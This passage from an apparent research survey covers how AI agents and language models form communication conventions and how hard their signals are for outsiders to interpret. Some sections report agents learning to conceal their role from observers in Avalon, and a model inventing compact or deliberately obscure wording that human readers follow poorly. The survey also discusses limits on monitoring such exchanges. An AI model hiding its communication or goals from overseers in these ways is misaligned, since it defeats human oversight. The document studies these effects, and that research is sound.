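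The comparison with other-play and off-belief learning is somewhat uneven, because those methods assume that strangers can't coordinate by the names or order of their options. A language model, however, reads a written description, and different models have learned from much of the same human writing. Two programs could both match the first flag in the description with the first direction, just as two people might. This shared background works like communal common ground and may explain part of the programs' success, but it would help less with a partner that lacked it.

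### When being understood is costly

An agent whose interests conflict with its partner's may do better if the partner can't infer its goals from its actions. Avalon is a game of this kind, with two spies among five players. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and the player then does something that spies do 60% of the time and loyal players 20%. By Bayes' rule, the observer's probability that the player is a spy rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A spy could avoid this by choosing an action that loyal players take as often as spies do.

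An earlier method, Bayesian Belief Manipulation, gives agents an extra reward for actions that conceal their role, the reverse of Tian and colleagues' reward for being understood. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026), an agent estimates how its actions will change each observer's beliefs over the next few steps, and a second network learns how valuable those beliefs are for winning. The agent can therefore learn to hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies, without a separate reward for concealment or openness.

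They compared the methods in three games, including Rescue-the-General and the coin game. In Rescue-the-General, one side tries to rescue a general and the other tries to kill him. In the coin game, players compete for coins and each player's role keeps changing. The table gives average results with standard errors.

| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Coin game, score |
|---|---|---|---|
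| No attempt to shape beliefs | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Fixed reward for concealment | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Shaping beliefs 3 steps ahead | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Shaping beliefs 5 steps ahead | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| Shaping beliefs 1 step ahead, with a separate estimate of what each observer sees | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – | – |

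Only the last row shows a clear gain. The other improvements are small compared with their uncertainty, and looking five steps ahead did worse than no shaping in Rescue-the-General. Sane and colleagues proved a bound that helps explain this, since it shows errors in the estimated beliefs adding up as the agent looks further ahead. The fixed reward for concealment did worse than no reward in all three games, though each difference is only about one standard error.

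The results suggest that agents gain from controlling what others believe, but they don't show how much of that gain comes from hiding. In Avalon, the successful agent had to model each observer separately because it needed to mislead some players and cooperate with others. All the agents had trained together, and Sane and colleagues leave open whether the strategies would work against new opponents.

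### When predicting an opponent helps

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2027, forthcoming), Petran and Edelkamp studied when such models are useful. Two agents compete for food on a small grid and can see only nearby squares. One version of the learning agent has a network that predicts where its opponent is heading, and a baseline version does not. They trained both versions against an opponent that goes for the nearest food, then tested them against two others. One picks a target at random. The other, a tracker, can see the whole grid and races to the food nearest the learning agent.

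The table shows how much more food the agent with the predictor collected on a map with seven scattered pieces, in settings where the baseline also trained well. The margins are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Opponent | Agent sees 2 squares away | Agent sees 5 squares away |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest food | +0.64 ± 0.20 | +0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Picks a target at random | +0.31 ± 0.31 | +0.52 ± 0.10 |
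| Tracks the agent | +0.12 ± 0.39 | +0.02 ± 0.09 |

The predictor made almost no difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's target depends on where the agent itself is going, which the agent already knows. Prediction also helped little on a map where the food was close together, because an agent that lost one piece could quickly reach another.

The researchers then switched off the predictions after training. In the settings shown in the table, this removed the agent's entire advantage in five of six cases, so the agent had been using the predictions. In settings where the baseline trained badly, the advantage was much larger, up to 1.5 pieces, but much of it remained with the predictions switched off. In those settings, the extra network mainly made training more stable. An agent with an opponent model can therefore outperform one without it for reasons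 unrelated to its predictions about the opponent. The baseline also lacked the record of past observations that the predictor used, so some of the benefit may have come from memory.

### Belief models and varied partners

Agents can learn to infer what kind of partner they have without a separate belief module. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played half their games with another learning agent and half with simple players with randomly drawn habits, and nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

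Agents that trained with many kinds of partners, without being told which kind they faced, learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only with other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents that knew from the start who their partner was. The researchers traced the difference to adaptation. An agent that meets many kinds of partners learns to work out a partner's habits and adjust to them during the game. A second agent can exploit this by making cooperation the first agent's best response while keeping more of the gains for itself. When both agents try this, each pushes the other toward cooperation. Agents that already knew who their partner was didn't need to learn to adapt, so this process never started.

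Training with varied partners has been less effective in other settings. In 2020, Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained a population of Hanabi agents, but this didn't produce high cross-play scores. In Overcooked V2, a method that trains an agent with a varied population scored between 1 and 46 in cross-play. It had the best earlier result on four of the six layouts, but scored far below the coding agents, which had practiced only with themselves.

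How agents can coordinate with strangers depends on where their signals get their meaning. The rules of Hanabi guarantee that hints are true, so off-belief agents could start from a hint's literal content and coordinate with strangers without practicing with a variety of partners. The lookout's flags have no literal content, so an agent can discover how a stranger uses them only from the results of several rounds. It is more likely to learn to do this if it has trained with partners who use the flags in different ways.

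## What language-model agents learn from each other

It is hard to tell what language models learn from each other because they share so much background. Two copies of a model may describe a shape in the same words before they exchange any messages. If they understand each other, they may have learned how their partner talks, or they may have talked alike from the start.

The agents' initial similarity can't by itself explain why they improve, because they are just as similar in the first round as in the last. But improvement doesn't prove that they have learned about each other, since practice at the task could help with any partner. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to replace the partner partway through, much as cross-play does with trained agents. Language models also change quickly, so a result for one model may not hold for its successors.

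### Naming abstract shapes

Psychologists use tangrams, abstract figures made from a few geometric pieces, to study how partners invent names. A sender describes one figure and a receiver picks it out of a set. After a few rounds, "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" may become "the dinosaur". Such a name is a partner-specific pact because it depends on what the two partners have said to each other, and another pair may settle on a different name.

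In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. They ran GPT-5 in October 2025 with its reasoning effort set to low, and released the results in February 2026. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten figures, swapping roles after every round. Each figure was the target once in every block of ten rounds. After each round, both partners saw which figure was the target and which one the receiver had picked. The human players were not told whether their partner was a person or a model.

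| Pair | Correct in the first ten rounds | Correct in the last ten rounds | Words per description at the start | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | – | about 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 were no more alike at the end than at the beginning, so their improvement must have come from something during the game. Jones and colleagues take the low initial accuracy as a sign that the copies built real conventions from their shared history. They could have done so fairly mechanically, because a receiver with the earlier rounds in its input could look up which figure a familiar description had meant before.

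The feedback also gave receivers a way to improve by elimination, since a receiver could rule out figures it remembered from earlier in a block. If it guessed at random among the rest, it would be right 29% of the time, compared with 10% if it guessed among all ten. Elimination alone can't explain an accuracy of 99%, but it could have contributed.

In the first ten rounds, mixed pairs had almost the same accuracy as pairs of GPT-5 copies, so being alike gave the copies no clear advantage. Similarity seems to have mattered later, when partners had to build on each other's descriptions. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry. In pairs of people, 68% of descriptions used only such comparisons, versus 5% in pairs of GPT-5 copies. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

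Senders generally reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. The one exception was GPT-5 describing figures to a person. It reused about as much of its previous description whether or not the person had understood it.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to make comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Descriptions in mixed pairs were then about as long as those in human pairs. Mixed pairs were a little more accurate than under the original instructions but still much less accurate than human pairs, and partners still repeated fewer of each other's words. Long messages were therefore not the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting the figures, so that each can build on what the other says.

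Two copies of GPT-5 with the new instructions were both accurate and brief. Their brevity is weak evidence about what GPT-5 does unprompted, because the researchers had told the models to be brief and had kept revising the instructions, using pairs like this one, until the descriptions looked human.

### Splicing conversations together

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, June 2026) directly tested whether partners' words depended on their shared history. It compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies (the August 2025 version, with high reasoning effort) with recordings of 42 human pairs who had played the same kind of game. The board held 20 colored pieces. A correct guess earned one point, while a wrong guess lost two points and let the receiver try again.

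As a control, they spliced together rounds from two different pairs whose speakers had described the same piece at about the same point in the game, and treated the two rounds as one conversation. The speakers in a spliced conversation both have experience with the piece but none with each other. If partners use the same words because of what they have said to each other, splicing should reduce the overlap in wording.

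The researchers measured the share of turns that contained at least one expression both partners used, after filtering out very common words and grouping close variants. For GPT-5, the share averaged 0.979 in real conversations and 0.982 in spliced ones. For people, it averaged about one in five in real conversations and almost zero in spliced ones, where only eight of the 21 pairs shared any expression.

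GPT-5's partners therefore used the same words whether or not they had a history together. Shared wording alone is not evidence of a pact, but the measure was too close to its maximum to rule one out. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, compared with about seven for people, and a 59-word turn will nearly always share something with another description of the same piece. A second measure, which tracked how much shared material each pair produced over time, showed a modest gap between real and spliced GPT-5 pairs in the middle rounds, so their history seems to have added a little.

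The human comparison was also looser than GPT-5's, because the researchers matched GPT-5's rounds by the exact piece but people's rounds only by the piece's outline. Two people in a spliced conversation might therefore have described pieces of different colors or sizes. This probably exaggerated the human collapse somewhat but is unlikely to account for all of it.

### Why the two studies disagree

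Both studies found that GPT-5 kept its descriptions long. Wang and colleagues found that people cut theirs by 47% the second time they described a piece, from 29 words to 15, while GPT-5 cut its own by only 4%, from 72 to 69. The studies disagree about whether GPT-5's partners learned from their exchanges. Jones and colleagues conclude that the partners formed conventions, while Wang and colleagues conclude that they succeeded without forming pacts.

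| | Jones and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Low | High |
| Rounds per pair | 50 | 20 on average |
| Times each figure came up | 5 | 1.7 on average |
| After a wrong guess | Both partners saw the target and the wrong choice, then moved on | The sender gave more details and the receiver tried again |
| Early success | 56% in the first ten rounds | 96% in the first 20 rounds, with repeated guesses allowed |
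| Control for shared history | None | Spliced conversations |

The difference in early success probably matters most. In the game with colored pieces, GPT-5 needed an average of 2.03 turns to reach a correct guess, barely more than one description and one reply, so the partners had little left to learn. In the other game, they misunderstood each other almost half the time at first, and each figure came up often enough that they could correct the misunderstandings.

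Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-5's success declined over the session, which they interpret as a failure to benefit from shared history. Each piece had a two-letter label that players were forbidden to mention, and every session ended when an agent mentioned one. There were 45 sessions and 45 unsuccessful rounds, so the failures were probably violations of this rule rather than misunderstandings.

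The two sets of results can both be right, because GPT-5 could have used the game's history to become more accurate without developing anything that only its partner would understand. Suppose that after 40 rounds of the game with ten figures, each copy switched partners and played with a copy from another pair that had also played 40 rounds. If accuracy stayed near 99%, the copies had learned how to describe these figures, whereas a fall back toward 56% would mean that what they had learned worked only with their original partners. Neither study includes this test. Splicing shows which words agents use, but no receiver ever has to act on a spliced conversation.

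Other details of the task may matter too. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with those of Zeng and colleagues (2026), who had partners describe pictures of baskets without swapping roles. In that experiment, pairs of models became less accurate from round to round.

### Training a model to shorten its messages

People shorten their descriptions partly because talking takes effort, but GPT-5 had no comparable reason to be brief. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave two smaller models, Gemma-3-12B and Pixtral-12B, such a reason by training them to produce messages that were both successful and short.

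The researchers simulated games between a sender model and a receiver model, each game with four images and 20 rounds. In each round, the sender produced four descriptions and the receiver guessed the image from each one. The researchers took the shortest description that led to a correct guess and trained the sender to prefer it to any that was longer or had failed. They used no recordings of people forming conventions.

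The trained Gemma model then described images to human receivers. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The model mostly reused words from its earlier descriptions and dropped words that were no longer necessary. In later rounds, people responded faster to it than to models without this training.

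Vaduguru and colleagues had to train for both success and brevity. A model trained only for success lengthened its messages by 7% over the game. When the model was trained only for brevity, a GPT-5-mini receiver did little better than chance.

This shows that a model can form conventions that people understand, but it doesn't contradict the failure of GPT-5's mixed pairs, because the trained model was always the sender and never had to adopt a name that a person proposed. The experiment also doesn't show that the model tracked what each listener knew. A general habit of repeating whatever had worked, in fewer words, could produce the same pattern.

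### Inventing a code from scratch

Models that describe pictures can rely on English. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, July 2026) removed that option in a version of Lewis's signaling game. Its experiments used two copies of gpt-5.4-mini and eight objects, each red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw the same four objects. The sender knew which was the target and sent a short string of letters with no agreed meaning. The receiver guessed the target, and both then learned the answer. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

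The agents could remember the last 20 rounds, and the researchers varied what else the agents could keep. The table gives average accuracy over three runs with 27 possible messages.

| What each agent could use besides the last 20 rounds | Rounds 1 to 50 | Rounds 151 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A public table of which messages had worked | 72% | 83% |
| Nothing | 40% | 66% |
| A private notebook | 55% | 65% |
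| A private list with ten entries | 39% | 53% |
| A private list and a note for general rules | 50% | 46% |

Agents with the public table could look up the code. The others had to work it out from their own experience, and all did better than chance. With 25 possible messages, agents with a notebook reached 87%, compared with 75% for those without one.

With exactly eight messages, one for each object, both kinds of agent averaged only 54%. Some runs went well and the rest got stuck, much like the urn learners that settled into partial pooling. If two objects ended up with the same message early on, only one message was left unused. The sender had to move one of the two objects to that message, and the agents rarely coordinated on this change.

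A notebook also created a problem, because senders sometimes reassigned a message to another object after the receiver had learned the old meaning. This may explain why accuracy with a notebook rose to 77% in the third quarter of the game and then fell to 65%.

### How receivers coped with an overlapping code

Agents with no notebook were right 66% of the time, even though an average of 75% of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver could often still pick the right object because it had to choose among only four candidates.

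Suppose a message stands for both the small red circle and the large red circle, and the small one is the target. The other three candidates come from the remaining seven objects, so the large red circle is among them with probability 3/7. When it is absent, the message is clear. When it is present, the receiver has to guess between the two. The chance of success is

4/7 + 3/7 × 1/2 = 11/14, or about 79%.

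A code in which every message had two meanings could therefore have done better than the agents, so they must have made other mistakes, such as using a message inconsistently.

Both agents saw the four candidates, so the receiver's extra information was not a private belief. The sender could tell when an ambiguous message would be clear, as in the models where both players already know the context. One sender with a notebook assigned letters to colors, shapes and sizes, and planned to signal size only when necessary. The receiver in that run instead kept a list of whole messages and the objects they stood for. The pair still reached 88%, and their success didn't reveal that they had different accounts of the same code.

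### Codes between different models

Two copies of gpt-5.4-mini might tend toward the same code, so their similarity could still have helped them. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, September 2026) used models from different companies. In its game, GLM-5 sent messages to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which chose from eight candidate objects. Each object was a string of four letters, and each message was a string of 12 symbols from another alphabet.

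After each batch of rounds, another program rewrote each agent's instructions based on that agent's own results, but the models themselves did not change. The sender and receiver then succeeded on 91% of objects that had never come up before. A receiver that knew no code and only looked for repeated patterns would have succeeded on 59%.

The agents may also have been alike because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote both sets of instructions and could have favored the same code each time. But this wasn't enough for them to agree without evidence from their exchanges. When they played without a memory of recent rounds, the rewritten instructions led to only 45% success. The sender's instructions contained a clear code, while the receiver's told it not to assume one.

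In a harder game, that evidence was scarce. The messages were too short to give each letter its own block of symbols, so the sender had to encode the whole object as a single number. The pair did little better than chance. When Anand and colleagues gave the receiver the sender's rule, it was right 97% of the time, so it could use the rule but had not been able to infer it. Only 30 of 471 rounds had succeeded, and the receiver's memory of 19 rounds held about one success on average. Three successes are usually enough to identify the rule, but only if the receiver already knows what kind of rule to look for.

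The researchers then penalized the sender for reusing messages, kept successes in the receiver's memory longer, and let the sender settle on a rule first. With these changes, some runs succeeded.

### Populations that settle on a name

In the population version of the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies of the same model play the game. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

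In each round, two paired agents each chose one of ten letters. Each earned 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was given a record of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a population or that its partner kept changing. With all four models, the whole group came to use one letter, though the letter could differ between runs. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

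When Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M, an agent that had just succeeded repeated its letter more than 99% of the time. One that had just failed switched to its partner's letter 97% of the time. These simple habits are enough to spread a name, and they don't require beliefs about any particular partner.

The habits differed between the two letters. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but one that played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45% of the time. An agent with no history showed no clear preference between the letters, but by the third round these differences favored M, and each success with M made further successes more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears only when agents interact.

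Such biases differ between models. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran similar games with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, using pairs of words instead of letters. Given "her" and "his", populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although individual agents had shown nearly identical preferences.

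Larger groups were also more predictable. In a small group, a few chance matches early could decide which word the group adopted. Above a certain size, a population that reached agreement always settled on the same word. This size varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that what agents agree on no longer counts as a convention when repeated runs can't produce a different outcome. This fits Lewis's requirement that a convention be arbitrary. The agents inherited small preferences from training, and interaction amplified them. In a large enough group of identical models, agents still respond to each other, but their similarity determines what they agree on.

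### Are the models recalling a known game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the populations in the *Science Advances* study may have discovered nothing. Researchers have written about naming games for decades, and their papers are probably in the models' training data. The agents might recognize the game and reproduce what they learned about it in training.

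Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the description of the game and asked whether it reminded them of anything. Most identified it as a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting how the game would end, though many did so correctly. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code kept only the matching name after a success, which would make agreement almost automatic.

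In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers defended the rule about matching names as a standard part of the naming game. Their measurements of Llama 3.1 provide a better answer. Given a record of a successful round and a free choice between two letters, the model almost always repeated the letter that had succeeded.

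To address recall, they pointed out that every model they asked described the game as having one partner. The models recommended keeping the first name that worked, but if agents did this, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree. The agents were therefore unlikely to be following a memorized account of how populations reach agreement. They may still have been following a memorized two-player strategy, since a rule such as "repeat what works and otherwise copy your partner" would also produce agreement across a population.

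Flint Ashery and colleagues also cited experiments in which a few agents always used a different name. If there were enough of these agents, the whole population switched to their name. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. These results rule out a script that fixes the final name in advance. They are weaker evidence against a recalled strategy, because agents that copy their partners after a failure would also adopt the name used by a persistent minority.

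Nothing in the theory of naming games favors M over Q, so knowledge of the theory can't explain why Llama 3.1 populations prefer M. It also can't explain why those populations sometimes abandoned an established name for a stronger one when no minority was pushing for the change. These differences between models must come from how each model responds to its history. They are evidence that the agents aren't recalling a published result, but also that agreement depends on quirks the agents share.

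A later study, *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), helps narrow the dispute. It ran a naming game with 24 copies of GPT-4o and no stated rewards, and the population still moved toward one of several equivalent names. Agreement therefore doesn't depend on recognizing a table of payoffs, though GPT-4o could have recognized the naming game itself.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 12 models. In human experiments, a minority of about 21% to 25% could overturn a convention. If models were reproducing what they had read about people, their thresholds should fall near that range. The researchers could estimate thresholds for seven models, and none fell within that range. Two were at 20% and five were at 30% or more. Two other models never formed a convention, although most models in Barrie and Törnberg's test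 had recognized this kind of game.

The evidence therefore counts against the idea that models replay the known outcome of a naming game, but they may still be recalling a good way to play. This possibility matters more for whether models can discover how to coordinate than for whether they learn from their partners, because even an agent that knows the best strategy has to find out which name the others are using. Barrie and Törnberg note that people bring such knowledge too, and cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

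## What an outsider can learn from the signals agents exchange

Two agents can understand each other perfectly while a listener who knows their whole code can't tell what they are talking about. This happens when the receiver combines the signal with something the listener doesn't know, even if the agents aren't trying to hide anything.

### A perfect codebook is not enough

In the four-machine building, Iris can hear which floor a breakdown is on, so her partition is 12|34. Suppose a dispatcher who has read the fault report uses the language 13||24, with one signal for "machine 1 or 3" and another for "machine 2 or 4". A guard with a copy of the codebook listens in.

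A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely machines takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The signal supplies one bit and the noise supplies the other, so Iris always knows which machine has failed. The guard has only the bit from the signal and must guess between two machines.

The guard can't tell from the signals how much they help Iris, either. Compare two languages that look equally informative from outside.

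| Meanings of the two signals | Guard learns from the signal | Iris learns from the signal | Guard names the machine | Iris names the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 3" and "2 or 4" | 1 bit | 1 bit | half the time | always |
| "1 or 2" and "3 or 4" | 1 bit | nothing | half the time | half the time |

A guard who also sees which machine Iris repairs can identify the fault afterwards, and can infer that she can tell machine 1 from 3 and machine 2 from 4. But Paul, who checks for leaking water and has the partition 14|23, would also go to the right machine every time. The guard therefore can't learn from any number of repairs whether the receiver goes by noise or by water.

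### Succeeding with opposite interpretations

Iris and the dispatcher use the same codebook, but *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents can succeed every time without sharing one. In its game, one agent sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and another agent in a separate room opens or closes a switch. Each light has one right act, but neither agent knows which. The sender never sees the act, the receiver never sees the light, and both learn only whether the round earned 1 or −1. Each agent plays both roles, and tracks which signals have worked for each light when it sends and for each act when it receives.

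The researchers measured shared interpretation by asking what the sender would have done if it had received its own signal. The sender's intent is met if the sender would have chosen the same act as the receiver.

After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward, but the sender's intent was met only 49% of the time on average over 1,000 runs. It was nearly always met in some pairs and almost never in about as many others.

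Suppose opening the switch is right for red and closing it is right for green. Agent A sends *x* for red, and agent B has learned to open the switch on *x*. When B sends, it uses *x* for green, and A has learned to close the switch on *x*. Every round succeeds because the agents have learned a separate code for each direction, and the game doesn't require the two codes to match. If A assumed that B responded to *x* as A does, it would wrongly conclude that closing the switch was right for red.

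The researchers then changed who could interact and let the agents play another 10,000 rounds.

| Agents at first | Reward | Intent met | Change | Reward at the end | Intent met at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three, two of whom never interact | 0.99 | 50% | Those two begin to interact | 0.71 | 69% |

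The misunderstanding caused no problems until the agents met new partners. Pairs that interpreted the signals the same way could accommodate a newcomer, but pairs with opposite interpretations mostly could not.

An agent interprets a signal the same way whoever sends it, so any two agents that send to the same receiver must use the same code. When three agents all interact, every two of them share the third as a receiver. Two agents alone have no shared receiver, so they can use different codes. A newcomer who joins such a mismatched pair hears both codes and can't interpret both correctly.

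Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents who all interact with each other. Requiring every pair to interact looks too strict, because by the same reasoning, five agents in a ring, each interacting only with its two neighbors, would also have to agree on one code.

The result also depends on each agent's sending habits being independent of its receiving habits. Barr's simulated agents used one code for both roles, so they couldn't have misunderstood each other in this way. The risk is greatest for agents that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines. The separate rooms were meant to represent this situation.

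### Signals that nobody uses

Agents' success can mislead an outsider. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that patterns in the messages can mislead too. They distinguished positive signaling, in which messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does.

Researchers trained pairs of neural agents on games with randomly drawn payoffs. Both agents saw the payoffs and could send a message before acting. The researchers measured how much an agent's message revealed about its own next act. In games where each agent had two possible acts, the score was 0.202, well above the score for random messages, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

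The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The score was 0.198, practically the same as before, although receivers could not have learned anything from the messages. The pattern arose because each agent used much of the same network to choose both its act and its message. When the researchers used separate networks for the two choices, the score fell to 0.028.

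A better test of listening is to change the message and see whether the receiver's behavior changes. In the original pairs, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two acts and 99.9% of games with eight. The agents could already predict each other from the payoffs, so the messages added little.

Lowe and colleagues also warn that simply comparing messages with the receiver's acts can miss real listening if the receiver's response depends on context. In the example of the four machines, suppose the guard records only whether Iris repairs a fan or a pump.

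| | Signal for "1 or 3" | Signal for "2 or 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from the ground floor | fan | pump |
| Noise from upstairs | pump | fan |

After either signal, Iris repairs a fan half the time and a pump half the time. The guard would find no relationship between the signal and the kind of machine, even though the signal determines which kind she repairs on each floor.

### Translating a message by the belief it produces

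Neither kind of test shows what a message means. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes that a message and a phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs. The agents in the study sent each other strings of numbers, and there were no example translations into English.

Let *a* be what the sender sees, *b* what the receiver sees and *z* the message. A receiver who knows how senders use messages should believe

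p(*a* | *z*, *b*) = p(*z* | *a*) p(*a*, *b*) / Σ p(*z* | *a*′) p(*a*′, *b*),

where the sum runs over everything the sender might have seen. The method calculates this belief for the agents' message, and again for each English phrase, using records of people playing the same game. It then picks the phrase whose belief is closest on average across the contexts in which agents use the message.

If the signal is "1 or 3" and Iris hears the noise from the ground floor, the formula gives machine 1 with certainty. If the interpreter doesn't know what Iris heard, the formula gives machines 1 and 3 a probability of one half each. The translation "1 or 3" is then correct, but it is not what Iris understood that day.

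A translation that preserves beliefs can lead to the wrong act. In one of the paper's examples, one language has a name for every shape and another has words only for "few sides" and "many sides". The listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. "Many sides" is the truer translation of "hexagon", but "few sides" makes the listener pull the right lever. The researchers chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. They also proved that a rational listener loses at most √(2*D*) if the average distance between the beliefs is at most *D* and rewards range from 0 to 1. The guarantee is loose, since even a distance of 0.02 allows a loss of 0.2.

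The method did better than the alternatives at naming colors and describing birds, but a driving game was much harder. In the game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to avoid colliding, and a listener had to tell from a message which of two situations the sender was in. Agents identified the situation correctly from each other's messages 85% of the time. A model of a human listener was right 77% of the time with human messages but only 57% with translated agent messages. Its accuracy was 50% with randomly chosen translations and 45% when the translation was the phrase people used most often in the same situations.

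Andreas and colleagues assumed that both agents use and interpret messages according to the same policy. The mismatched pairs in the game with the light and the switch violate this assumption, so a translation based on how A sends *x* would be wrong about how A interprets it.

### Finding the features and rules behind a code

An interpreter can also study which parts of a situation a convention depends on. Muglich and colleagues did this with their belief models, which predict hidden cards in Hanabi. The models distinguished most sharply between different values of three features: which cards a hint had pointed out, the last action, and the number of cards left in the deck. The researchers inferred that the agents' conventions rely mostly on these features.

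They also compared models that predicted a card's exact identity with models that predicted what it was good for, such as playing or discarding. For agents trained by self-play, a model's success on a new agent was more closely related to how well that agent played with the training agents when the model predicted what the card was good for. This suggests that these agents' hints conveyed how to use a card rather than which card it was. Hints from agents trained by other-play did convey the card's identity. The evidence is indirect because the researchers looked for patterns in the models and did not test how players responded to altered hints.

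*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a program that searches for rules in agents' messages. The program groups messages by some property of the picture the sender saw, such as whether it contains a circle. It then looks for positions that hold the same symbol throughout a group, and discards positions that never change in any group.

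They tested the program on ten senders describing pictures of two shapes, and it found 6, 8 or 10 rules per sender, depending on how the agents processed the images. In the six-rule case, seven of the ten positions in every message never changed, which left three to interpret. Some patterns identified certain shapes or showed that both were filled in, but none indicated how the shapes were arranged. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, the program found 12 to 25 rules per sender.

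The rules were easiest to interpret where the agents communicated worst. In the six-rule case, receivers picked the right picture only 24% of the time, so the lack of a rule for arrangement may mean the senders never conveyed arrangement. With photographs, receivers were right about 95% of the time, but at least one sender tended to use a whole message for a single concept, such as skateboarding. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that their program may struggle with such codes.

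The program can also find only rules about properties the researcher listed. With the language 13||24, grouping by floor would put both signals in each group, and so would grouping by fan or pump, so the program would find no rule for either property even though the code is perfectly regular. It also doesn't check what receivers do, so, like the first test by Lowe and colleagues, it can find patterns that no receiver uses.

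### Wording that outsiders struggle to follow

Language models usually write to each other in ordinary language, but outsiders can misunderstand even human conversation. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) describes an experiment by Schober and Clark (1989) in which people matched picture cards to a speaker's descriptions. Listeners who could talk to the speaker matched nearly all the cards correctly. Those who heard every word but couldn't take part were right about 80% of the time in the first round and 90% by the fourth.

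The gap can be much larger when models invent words. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an older model, described one of ten invented flags. Fifteen people and another copy of GPT-4o tried to identify the flag without being told about any special vocabulary.

| Sender's description | People correct | GPT-4o correct |
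|---|---|---|
| Up to five words of ordinary English | 85% | 97% |
| One word from a concise language the sender had invented | 43% | 71% |

The invented words account for only part of the drop, because the descriptions were also shorter. In a separate test with flags, GPT-4o's accuracy with ordinary English was 94% when descriptions had up to five words and 78% when they had one. But the concise language helped agents who knew it. With descriptions of about ten characters, a receiver that had the sender's word list was right 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary English of the same length.

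When the researchers asked for wording that outsiders would find hard to follow, human readers did even worse, though still better than chance. Copies of the sender's model generally followed it better than other models did, even without the word list. A similar model may therefore be a better monitor than a person, but it also shares the background that lets the agents understand each other.

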